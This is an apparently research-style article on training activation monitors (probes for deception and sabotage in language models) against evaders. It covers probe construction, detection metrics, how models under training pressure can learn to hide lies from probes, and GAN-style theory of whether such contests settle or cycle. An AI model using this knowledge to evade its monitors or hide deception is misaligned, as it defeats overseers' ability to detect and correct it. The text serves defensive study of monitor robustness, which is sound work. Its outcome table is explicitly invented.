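# Training activation monitors against learned evasion: whether the contest settles, cycles or leaves monitors breakable

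## Activation monitors and the ways of training against them

An activation monitor is a detector that uses a neural network's activations, the many intermediate values the network computes as it processes an input. In a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, the monitor turns some of these values into a score for one property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a weapon or whether the model's answer is a lie. Researchers also call it a white-box monitor because it needs access to the model's internals, while a black-box monitor uses only the text.

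Activation monitors are attractive partly because they are cheaper to run than a second language model that reads every transcript. As *GateWatch* (2026) points out, the monitored model computes its activations anyway. Activations may also carry information that the text lacks, since two models can write the same denial when only one of them is lying.

A monitor creates an incentive to evade it. An outside attacker may look for wording that keeps the monitor's score low. Training may also push the monitored model towards low scores, so evasion can arise without anyone intending it. In both cases, the *evader* is whatever an optimization process is adjusting so that the monitor does not fire. Developers can respond by retraining the monitor, and the evader can then adapt again. Whether this contest settles, cycles or leaves the monitor as breakable as before depends on details of the set-up,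 including what the monitor measures.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in a model with 8 billion parameters and 80 in one with 70 billion. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running total, called the residual stream, that goes through the whole model. Each layer takes its input from the total by a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. This description makes it clear why simple detectors might work. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

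Information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so a monitor that reads the stream at a middle layer can pick up what earlier layers computed. Because layers read from and write to the stream through linear maps, it is at least plausible that a weighted sum of the stream's dimensions will recover something useful.

### Fitting a probe and scoring a text

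A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, show the usual method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They inserted each of 306 true facts twice as the assistant's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They cut off the last five words so that the sentence could still end truthfully or not. The remaining words are identical in both versions, so any difference in their activations has to come from the instruction.

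Logistic regression then looks for a list of weights w and an offset b such that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes out near 1 when the activation vector x belongs to a deceptive example and near 0 when it belongs to an honest one. Fitting means minimizing the sum, over all examples, of −log(the probability given to the correct label), plus a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from leaning on accidents of the sample. With the penalty there is exactly one minimum, so the same data always yield the same probe, and quickly. A cruder method skips the fitting: subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and use the difference as the direction w.

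Building a monitor also requires choosing which layer's activations to use. Bajwa and Poesio tried all 32 layers and chose the earliest one that ranked held-out examples best, which was layer 12 for detecting deception and layer 20 for detecting high-stakes conversations.

A monitor scores each token in a reply and must combine the scores into one. Averaging suits evidence that is spread through the text. Taking the maximum lets a single incriminating token set off the alarm, but a longer text has more chances of an accidental high score. Attention pooling learns how to weight the tokens. A learned query vector rates each token's relevance, a softmax function converts the ratings into weights that add up to one, and the probe classifies the weighted average of the activations. No method is best for every task. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, averaging did best on high-stakes conversations,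 while the last token alone did best for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), because in their data the answer is usually clear from the final word.

### True positives, false positives and AUROC

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold set by the operator. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good cases that it flags. Suppose a service produces a million responses and 0.1% of them are harmful. A monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful responses but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

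Researchers more often quote a figure that needs no threshold, the AUROC. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. A value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks the cases backwards. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but it averages over all thresholds, including those with too many false positives for any operator to use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected runs in which AI agents misreported their work to the user, replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model and scored each run by its highest-scoring token. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs (7 of 37). It caught 56.8% at a 2%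 rate and all of them at 5%.

Checking a task repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, over ten independent checks of one harmless task. In his test on agents facing planted malicious instructions, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 bad cases at the threshold he had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate. The sample was smaller than he had required beforehand, but it is enough to show that good ranking does not guarantee a usable alarm. He also calculates that certifying a threshold with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% false-alarm rate. The same formula gives 299 for a rate of 1%.

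Small errors in setting the threshold can also distort a probe's reported performance. A well-known 2025 deception probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had a reported true positive rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold and put the corrected figure at 73.2%.

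### How well probes work when nobody is evading them

The strongest results of late 2026 come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), a paper from the research group FAR.AI. The team assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that contradicts what the model has reason to believe, and trained four kinds of probe on the activations of large open-weight models. The simplest kind averages many linear probes. The most elaborate is a small neural network that takes activations from six layers at every token of the final exchange.

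Hollinsworth and colleagues tested sabotage detection on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task during an ordinary job. After each step they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and a ready-made answer. The probe scored the activations over that answer. On two sets of these jobs, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best text monitors without access to the agent's reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976, at far greater expense. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where one probe on the biggest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. They set each threshold on the same episodes they scored, which inflates every detector's results, and they expect false positives to be a problem in real deployments.

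They also tested lies that no reader of the transcript could detect. Eight models had been trained to have hidden goals and denied having them. On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, who had tested two probe designs of their own. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers correctly passed) fell from 0.85 and 0.81 on lies told under instruction to 0.52 and 0.65 on trained-in lies. Broader training data seem to have fixed much of that problem. It is less certain how much the probes themselves contributed, because a baseline that asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies, did about as well.

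The probe still missed many false denials from one of the eight models, which promoted a fictional cloud provider only to enterprise customers. It caught 94% of them when the prompt named an enterprise customer, but only 2% when it named a free-tier customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free-tier role the model may in some sense not believe that it has the goal. Even if they are right, an auditor who used the probe only in that role would miss nearly all of the model's false denials.

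Role-play causes trouble for lie-detection probes more generally. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models speak as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who deny established facts. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. But the prompt alone gave away the label in that comparison, so a probe could score well just by detecting the prompt. When true and false answers came from the same character prompt, several probes' scores fell sharply, one of them from 0.901 to 0.328.

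A further test suggests why. The researchers asked for an answer in square brackets, then compared a wrong answer in brackets with a right answer without them. Nearly every earlier probe rated the wrong answer as more honest. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions, which correlated with honesty in their training data. A new probe trained on data without that correlation scored 0.976 on the shared-prompt test. Other spurious cues probably remain to be found, because an older probe on another model passed every test for such cues and still scored 0.171 under the shared prompt.

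Deception probes also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Bajwa and Poesio's probes fell from a perfect 1.000 on familiar data to 0.722 at best on new data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports an average of 0.732 when a probe trained on one set of lies in a 70-billion-parameter model is tested on others. In July 2026, nineteen teams competed in Cadenza Labs' lie-detection contest, *Aletheia's Quest*. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account by one of the leading teams, the organizers' baseline probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64, and every linear probe the team retested did very well on some kind of lie but fell below chance on another. The team's best entry scored 0.945 but relied mostly on a language model judging the text.

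Fine-tuned language models have the same problem as linear probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to report lies. The models scored 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. The researchers suspect that some faulty labels contributed to the drop, since a model playing a company spokesman may be acting a part rather than lying in the ordinary sense.

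### Three contests

In all of these tests the detector moves last. Cadenza Labs had the lies produced before the teams built their detectors, and the teams could submit a new version every half hour. Cooney and colleagues say they put no adversarial pressure on their detectors. Adding an evader changes the order of moves, and there are three common ways to add one.

In the simplest setup, a developer trains a monitor, deploys it and leaves it alone, and an outside attacker then searches for inputs that get past it. The developer sees none of the attacks until they arrive. The model's weights never change, so the attacker can influence the activations only through the input text. Attackers vary widely in how much they know. Someone who uses the model over the internet may learn only whether a request went through. Someone with a copy of the model and the monitor can compute gradients through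 the probe, which show how the score would respond to a small change in the input.

A developer who collects those attacks and refits the monitor on them starts a contest in which the two sides take turns. The defender trains on past attacks, and the attacker trains against the current monitor, with access to at least its verdicts. The attacker may use gradients through the probe to optimize its inputs, while the defender uses gradients to update the probe's weights. Cooney and colleagues describe a related red-team and blue-team game, in which one team builds models that lie and the other tries to catch them at an acceptable false positive rate. In an experiment, who trains last depends on when the researchers stop. In deployment it tends to be the attacker, unless the defender never stops refitting.

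In the remaining contest, the developer controls both sides and sees everything. Smith and Chughtai (2025) note that a deception detector could monitor a model during evaluation or deployment, or become part of its training. If it is used in training, the monitored model becomes the evader, and the activations that the probe was fitted to change as the model's weights change. What signal from the probe reaches the model depends on where in training the probe is used.

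Under *direct pressure* the probe's score is a term in the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = task loss + λ · s(h)

Here h stands for the activations, s for the probe's score and λ for the weight of the penalty. Training passes the gradient of this sum back through the probe into the activations, and then into the model's weights. For a linear probe, the gradient of the raw score with respect to h is w, the probe's weights. Every training example therefore provides the exact direction in which the activations would have to move to lower the score, with one number per dimension (8,192 in a model like Llama 3.3 70B).

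*Indirect pressure* passes on much less information about the probe. The probe's output changes a reward, a label or the selection of training examples, but no gradient goes through the probe. In reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely, an alarm might subtract a fixed amount from the reward, and training then updates the model's weights using that single number per response. Labels affect the model even less directly. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, for example, a lie detector's verdicts influence simulated human judgments about which of two responses is better, and those judgments become the training data. Indirect pressure can still change activations, because training also makes the internal states that accompany the favoured responses more common.

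A *frozen probe* is left unchanged throughout training, so the model moves last and can leave the probe out of date. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A probe fitted before such a rotation would then point in the wrong direction, even though no information had been lost. An *updated probe*, which the developer refits repeatedly to the changing model, can follow such shifts if the refits come often enough. After training, the developer can also run a *refit test*, fitting a fresh probe to the finished model to see whether the property is still readable. A *held-out monitor*, which plays no part in training or selection, serves as an independent check.

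### Settling, cycling and staying breakable

A contest settles when neither side can gain by making another small change. Both then stop changing, and the TPR at a fixed FPR stays constant. This may not be reassuring, because the contest can settle with a model that has become honest, leaving the probe nothing to flag, or with one that still lies while the probe does no better than chance. These outcomes look alike if we measure only how often the probe raises an alarm, which is why the refit test and the held-out monitor matter.

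The contest would cycle if, for example, a monitor could watch only one of two signals and an evader could suppress only one. When the monitor watches the first signal, the evader suppresses it. The monitor then switches to the second, the evader suppresses that instead, and the monitor goes back to the first. Each refit works only until the evader adapts, so a plot of the true positive rate over the rounds would show a saw-tooth with no upward trend. Mathematicians have formal tests for whether two learning systems will cycle like this or converge, most of them developed for pairs of neural networks from 2014 onwards.

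A monitor remains breakable if a new evader with a realistic budget can still push its TPR down to a useless level, no matter how many rounds of retraining it has had. This can be true even when the contest seems to have settled, because the attacker used in training may have stopped finding attacks that another attacker could still find. Breakability is also a matter of degree. A monitor that once took ten attempts to break and now takes a hundred thousand is still breakable, but it is more useful to an operator who can ban an account after the fiftieth alarm, because the attacker would probably be banned before succeeding.

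## When two networks trained against each other settle down, 2014–2021

Most of the theory about paired learners comes from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two neural networks against each other. A generator G turns random noise z into a fake sample G(z), such as a picture of a handwritten digit. A discriminator D looks at a sample x and outputs the probability D(x) that x came from the real data. The pair is called a generative adversarial network (GAN). Much of the mathematics also applies to activation monitors, because the discriminator is a detector and the generator is an evader. Unlike people who train monitors, however, people who train GANs want the detector to lose.

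### An equilibrium where the detector fails

Training pushes a single quantity V in two directions. The discriminator's updates raise it and the generator's updates lower it:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average. The first term is high when D assigns high probabilities to real samples, and the second is high when D assigns low probabilities to fakes. A perfect discriminator would reach V = 0, the maximum. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

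Suppose the generator stays fixed, and real and fake samples occur at x with densities p_real(x) and p_fake(x). The discriminator then does best by maximizing p_real log D + p_fake log(1 − D) at each x, and setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

Putting this back into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. So the generator does best by matching the real data's distribution exactly. At that point D* is 1/2 for every sample and V is −log 4, or about −1.386.

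For a monitor, activations from honest answers take the place of the real samples, and activations from lies take the place of the fakes. A monitor that outputs 1/2 for every answer has an AUROC of 0.5. Any threshold flags everything or nothing, and breaking the ties at random gives equal true and false positive rates, so at a 1% false positive rate the monitor would catch 1% of the lies. The ideal outcome of training an image generator would therefore make a monitor useless, so a proof that the contest converges is not reassuring unless it also identifies the point of convergence.

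Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence under generous assumptions. They assumed that the networks can represent any function, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update, and that training adjusts the generator's distribution directly instead of through network weights. In their experiments, the discriminator took just one step for each generator step. Much of the later theory covers more realistic conditions such as this.

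### Circling in the game xy

The simplest game that shows the difficulty is f(x, y) = xy. One player chooses x to make the product small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player can change the product alone. The gradient with respect to x is y, and the gradient with respect to y is x, so if both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time,

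x ← x − ηy,  y ← y + ηx.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, calculated what this does to the distance from equilibrium. The cross terms cancel, leaving

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. A smaller step slows the spiral but cannot reverse it, because each joint step is at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium and so always ends farther away.

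The extragradient method fixes this by looking ahead. The players work out where an ordinary step would take them both, compute the gradients there, and apply those gradients from where they started:

x ← x − η(y + ηx),  y ← y + η(x − ηy).

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 for η = 0.1. After 100 steps the distance is about 0.61 of its original value.

A developer who refits a monitor after each wave of attacks is doing neither of these things, because the two sides take turns. In the toy game, x moves first to x′ = x − ηy, and y then responds to the new value, moving to y′ = y + ηx′. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, found a quantity that such turns leave unchanged. In this game it is

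x² + y² − ηxy.

The first move changes x² by −ηy(x + x′), and the second changes y² by ηx′(y + y′). The sum of these changes is η(x′y′ − xy), which is the change in ηxy, so x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. For any step size η below 2, points with the same value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium, so the players neither converge to it nor spiral away. With η = 0.1, the ellipse's long axis is only about 5% longer than its short one, and a lap takes about 63 steps.

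Bailey and colleagues also showed that, in games with more dimensions, the updates change the shape of a cloud of starting points but preserve its volume. Since the players also stay within a bounded region, they must keep returning close to where they began.

### What makes training converge near an equilibrium

Near an equilibrium, one round of training roughly multiplies the players' displacement from it by a matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues determine how much the displacement stretches or shrinks, and complex eigenvalues also rotate it. Training converges from any nearby starting point if every eigenvalue has a size below 1, and generally drifts away if any has a size above 1. In the xy game with simultaneous steps, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.1i. Their size is √1.01, so 100 rounds multiply the displacement by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, as before.

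Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, applied a continuous-time version of this test to GANs. They proved that training converges exponentially fast from close enough to an equilibrium, under four conditions:

- At the equilibrium, the generator reproduces the real data and the discriminator's raw score is zero on all of it.
- The loss function slopes and curves downwards at zero score, instead of being flat or a straight line.
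- Near the equilibrium, changing either network's weights either makes no difference to what matters or makes a difference that shows up in the curvature.
- All generators close to the equilibrium one produce samples over exactly the same region as the real data.

The curvature damps the discriminator's movement. The generator has no damping of its own at equilibrium, but it slows down through its connection to the discriminator. The Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant, lacks this damping because its loss is linear, and Nagarajan and Kolter showed that it can cycle forever. To fix this, they proposed adding a penalty to the generator's loss based on the size of the discriminator's gradient, so that the generator's updates partly account for how the discriminator will respond.

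They also give a weaker version of the first condition, which is more worrying for monitors. The generator need not match the real data if the discriminator is linear in its own parameters, as a linear probe is, and scores zero on both real and fake samples. Training can then settle while the two distributions still differ in ways the discriminator cannot express. A linear probe could similarly end up at chance while a more flexible probe could still detect the lie. A refit test using another linear probe on the same activations would probably miss the lie as well.

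The fourth condition often fails in practice because real data tend to lie on thin surfaces in a much larger space. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to the Dirac-GAN, in which all the real data are at the point 0, all the fakes are at a point θ, and the discriminator gives x the score ψx. A high score means "fake". This is also a linear probe in one dimension, with honest activations at 0, deceptive activations at θ and a probe weight of ψ.

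If θ starts positive, the discriminator learns a positive weight ψ, which pushes θ down towards zero. But ψ keeps growing as long as θ is positive, so it is largest when θ reaches zero, and θ overshoots. The weight must then turn negative before it can push θ back up. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² never changes. With alternating steps of ordinary size, Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles and no sign of convergence.

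Two remedies worked. Adding random noise to the samples spreads them out, so that the real and fake distributions overlap. Penalizing the discriminator's slope also works, and in the Dirac-GAN the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², the same kind of penalty on large weights that developers often use when fitting a probe. The eigenvalues of the continuous-time system become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²),

where f is the loss function. For any positive γ their real parts are negative, so training converges locally if the steps are small enough. With the usual logistic loss, f′(0) is 1/2 and the rotation disappears altogether at γ = 1.

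Mescheder and colleagues extended the proof to larger networks and used the penalty to train generators of 1,024-by-1,024-pixel faces. Without the penalty, training on these harder image tasks quickly collapsed to a narrow range of outputs. Several other well-known fixes, including giving the two networks different learning rates, failed even on the Dirac-GAN.

All of this helps a GAN reach θ = ψ = 0. In the probe version of the game, the deceptive activations then coincide with the honest ones and the probe's weight is zero, so it can't distinguish them. A developer who used the penalty to stop a monitor from cycling might only reach this useless equilibrium sooner.

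Other remedies change the updates instead of the loss. In the xy game with alternating steps, the average of all the positions so far approaches the equilibrium, even though the players themselves keep circling. With simultaneous steps the average diverges as well. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, argue that averaging the weights of deep networks is impractical, because the guarantees need a loss that is convex for one player and concave for the other. They propose optimistic updates, which count the newest gradient twice and subtract the previous one:

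x ← x − 2η·(current y) + η·(previous y),

and likewise for y with the signs reversed. The correction amounts to guessing where the opponent is heading. They proved that the last position converges, and not only the average, in games like xy where each player's payoff is linear in its own choice. With η = 0.1 and an ordinary first step, the distance after 100 steps is again about 0.61 of the original, using half as many gradient computations as the extragradient method.

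### Cycles that the remedies leave in place

It would be convenient if a good training algorithm could rule out cycles in general. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed that it cannot, by adding a small term to the xy game:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

For small positive ε, the players move away from the equilibrium at the origin and toward a closed loop at a distance of about √(4/3), or 1.15. No point on the loop is an equilibrium. Simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates all get trapped there. As their steps shrink, they all follow the same continuous-time path. They behave differently in the exact xy game only because its perfect circles are a borderline case that almost any small change to the game destroys.

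Averaging does not solve the problem either, since the average can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Adam, the standard optimizer for neural networks, failed on the same game. In another example, there is a stable equilibrium, but an unstable loop around it repels almost every run before it can get there.

Hsieh and colleagues call it an open question whether such loops occur in large GANs, and they don't claim that loops are the main reason GAN training fails. The examples still show that developers have to measure a contest's outcome, because they cannot infer it from the choice of optimizer.

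### When evasion costs something

A GAN's generator is trained only to fool the discriminator, but an evader facing a monitor usually has another goal as well. An attacker needs the model's answer to be useful, and a model in training is rewarded for doing its task. If the changes that lower the monitor's score also interfere with that other goal, the equilibrium shifts.

Take a one-dimensional example again. Let x be the gap between a model's average deceptive and average honest activation, and let a be the gap that suits the task best. Moving away from a costs (k/2)(x − a)². The probe's weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and training penalizes the model by λ times the probe's score. While the gap is positive the probe does best with a weight of 1, so the model minimizes

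(k/2)(x − a)² + λx.

The solution is x = a − λ/k, or zero if that would be negative. Suppose a is 2, k is 1, and individual activations are normally distributed around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The probe's AUROC is then 0.92 with no pressure, 0.86 at λ = 0.5 and 0.76 at λ = 1. From λ = 2 onwards, the gap is closed and the probe does no better than chance.

So the contest can settle with a monitor that is weaker than before but still works, if the pressure to evade is low compared with the task performance the model loses by evading. The payoffs no longer add up to zero, but minimax theory still applies because the monitor doesn't affect that loss. However, nobody knows k in advance, and a real model has thousands of dimensions, with different losses for each. To evade a frozen probe, the model has to close the gap in only one direction, which may reduce its performance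 very little. An updated probe can use any direction where a gap remains, so the model has to close all of them.

The game changes more if the evader can also succeed honestly. Suppose a model gets a reward of 0.7 for honest work, 1 for cheating that goes unnoticed and 0 for anything the monitor flags. With a 1% false positive rate, the average reward is 0.693 for honest work and 1 minus the true positive rate for cheating. Honest work therefore has the higher average reward once the monitor catches more than 30.7% of the cheating. A mediocre monitor might be enough to discourage cheating, if its detection rate stays above that threshold while the model adapts and if training finds the honest strategy.

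### Who moves last

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) points out that this concept comes from games in which both players move at once, and that it doesn't account for who goes first. But in deployment, the developer commits to a monitor first, and the attacker responds to it.

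In a simple example, a monitor can watch only one of two signals and an evader can suppress only one. If the evader knows which signal the monitor watches, it suppresses that one and the monitor catches nothing. If the monitor could choose after seeing the evader's choice, it would catch everything. If the monitor picks a signal at random for each case, after the evader has committed, it catches half, and the evader cannot lower that rate even if it knows the odds. Secret randomization removes the advantage of moving last, but it guarantees only a 50% catch rate.

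The order makes no such difference in the idealized GAN game. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows that a discriminator that commits first can do no better than output a constant, which is also what it does at the ordinary equilibrium. For networks of limited size, the order can matter a great deal. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) gives a game with no global or local Nash equilibrium. Even in such a game, a monitor's worst-case performance against evaders that respond to it is well defined, and it is probably what an operator cares about most.

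Moving first can even help the detector when its opponent has the option of being honest. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a powerful prover that always argues for "yes" and a weaker verifier that tries to answer correctly. The two have the same goal when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover has to deceive the verifier to win. The paper compares eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and in when the players see the problem.

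If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any information to reject the false claims. If both commit at once, reliable proof checking is an equilibrium, but so is the verifier ignoring the prover. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, every equilibrium is a rule that accepts true claims and rejects false ones. The verifier can be strict because the prover will respond to a strict rule by producing real proofs.

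The theorem assumes that there is a rule the prover can satisfy only when the claim is true. Deployed monitors also commit first, but the result applies to them only if there is a function of the activations that no lying model could satisfy. That is a far stronger requirement than a high AUROC on the lies a developer has collected so far.

### A table of monitors against evaders

Since theory does not settle the matter, the remaining option is to test saved versions of both players against each other. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues did this for GANs in *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018). They saved 20 generators and 20 discriminators from a single training run on photographs of house numbers and played every generator against every discriminator. The generators' win rates tracked training progress about as well as a standard measure of image quality.

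In a simpler task, once the generator became almost perfect, the discriminators stopped giving useful judgments, even about much earlier generators. Discriminators trained against ten past opponents could still judge those earlier generators. A monitor refitted only on the newest attacks could similarly lose its ability to detect older ones.

For monitors, the table can have a row for each version of the monitor and a column for each version of the evader, with each cell giving the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. Evader 1 adapts to monitor 1, the developer refits the monitor on evader 1 to get monitor 2, evader 2 adapts to monitor 2, and so on. The diagonal then shows how well each monitor detects the evader that adapted to it.

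The table covers only the evaders that took part in training. Anil and colleagues point out that a verifier can score well in training by recognizing a quirk of its particular opponent, without checking the proofs. To test for this, they froze the verifier and gave the other side far more resources, either by continuing to train the prover or by optimizing its messages directly. One of their tasks concerned the colour of a plus sign in a small image. The verifier could process only part of the image and depended on the prover to suggest where to look, though it could ignore the suggestion. The share of the verifier's "yes" answers that were correct stayed at 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages. For a verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover, that share was zero in both tests.

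The same test for a monitor is to freeze it, start a fresh evader and count the attempts the evader needs to push the true positive rate so low that the monitor is useless, say below 10%. An evasion should count only if the evader still achieves its real goal, since an attack that does nothing harmful has not beaten the monitor. One evader's failure is weak evidence that the monitor is robust, so it makes sense to try several different kinds.

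The invented numbers below show what the three outcomes might look like at a 1% false positive rate if each evader gets 1,000 attempts per training round.

| Outcome | Monitor | Evader 1 | Evader 2 | Evader 3 | Attempts needed by a fresh evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles | 1 | 5% | 25% | 30% | 300 |
| Settles | 2 | 88% | 70% | 69% | over 100,000 |
| Settles | 3 | 90% | 72% | 71% | over 100,000 |
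| Cycles | 1 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 300 |
| Cycles | 2 | 90% | 5% | 90% | 300 |
| Cycles | 3 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 300 |
| Stays breakable | 1 | 5% | 30% | 35% | 300 |
| Stays breakable | 2 | 95% | 5% | 30% | 320 |
| Stays breakable | 3 | 95% | 94% | 5% | 310 |

In the contest that settles, the diagonal goes from 5% to 70% and then to 71%. Monitor 3 is hardly different from monitor 2, and the newest evader does no better than the one before. Fresh evaders also fail, so the monitor seems to have settled at a useful level. If every entry in the last two rows had been 1%, the contest would also have settled, but at the GAN equilibrium.

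The other two contests are harder to tell apart. In both, the latest monitor's detection rate against the latest evader rises to 90% or more after each refit and drops back to 5% when the evader adapts. They differ when monitor 3 is tested against evader 1. In the cycling contest, monitor 3 catches only 5% of evader 1's bad cases because it has gone back to relying on the signal it used in the first round. Training on all the past evaders, rather than only the latest, might break that cycle. In the contest that stays breakable, monitor 3 catches 95%, so it has retained what it learned, but a new evader still gets past it in about 300 attempts. More rounds of the same training are therefore unlikely to help. If the attempts in the last column had risen from 300 to 3,000 to 30,000, the monitor would still be breakable, but retraining would be making evasion harder.

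The last column matters even when the contest looks settled in the other columns. If a fresh evader of a different kind needed only 300 attempts to evade monitor 3 in the first contest, that monitor would be no safer than monitor 1.

When the evader is the monitored model itself, the columns are snapshots of the model from different stages of training, and a low number can have more than one cause. Monitor 1 may miss the lies of snapshot 3 because the model has learned to hide them, or only because the model's activations have shifted since the developer fitted the probe. The same shift may make monitor 3 fail on snapshot 1, even if the contest isn't cycling. Fitting and testing a new probe on each snapshot would show whether the old one was merely out of date.

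## What earlier contests between detectors and learned evasion showed, 2016–2023

Researchers ran contests of this kind for years before anyone trained a large language model against a probe. Some trained image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them. Others trained a network to hide a message or a personal attribute from a second network that was learning to find it. The networks were small, but several of the experiments included a useful check, in which researchers trained a new opponent from scratch after the contest was over.

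### Adversarial training of image classifiers

A neural network that recognizes a ship in a photograph may call it a frog after changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call an altered input like this an adversarial example. The main defence is adversarial training, which generates such examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest as two nested problems:

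min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attacker adds an alteration δ from a permitted set S. In the main experiments on colour photographs, S allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If the defender could get it close to zero, no alteration in S would fool the network, including those found by attacks not yet invented.

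Training approximates the worst alteration by taking several gradient steps on the image, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the alteration as fixed during the training step. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

The nesting also changes the dynamics. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. If they take turns, they circle forever. But if y must lie between −1 and 1, and the second player finds its best reply before every move of x, then the first player is minimizing |x|, and x moves straight toward zero, apart from a final oscillation no larger than one step.

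Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training is strong. When Mądry and colleagues allowed large alterations but trained against a quick, one-step attack, the networks learned to handle that attack but had no robustness against a more thorough one. With the thorough attack, 100,000 random restarts on the same image all ended at similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The networks also had to be large enough, since small ones trained against the thorough attack assigned every image the same label.

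On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, their best network classified 45.8% of attacked images correctly. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training.

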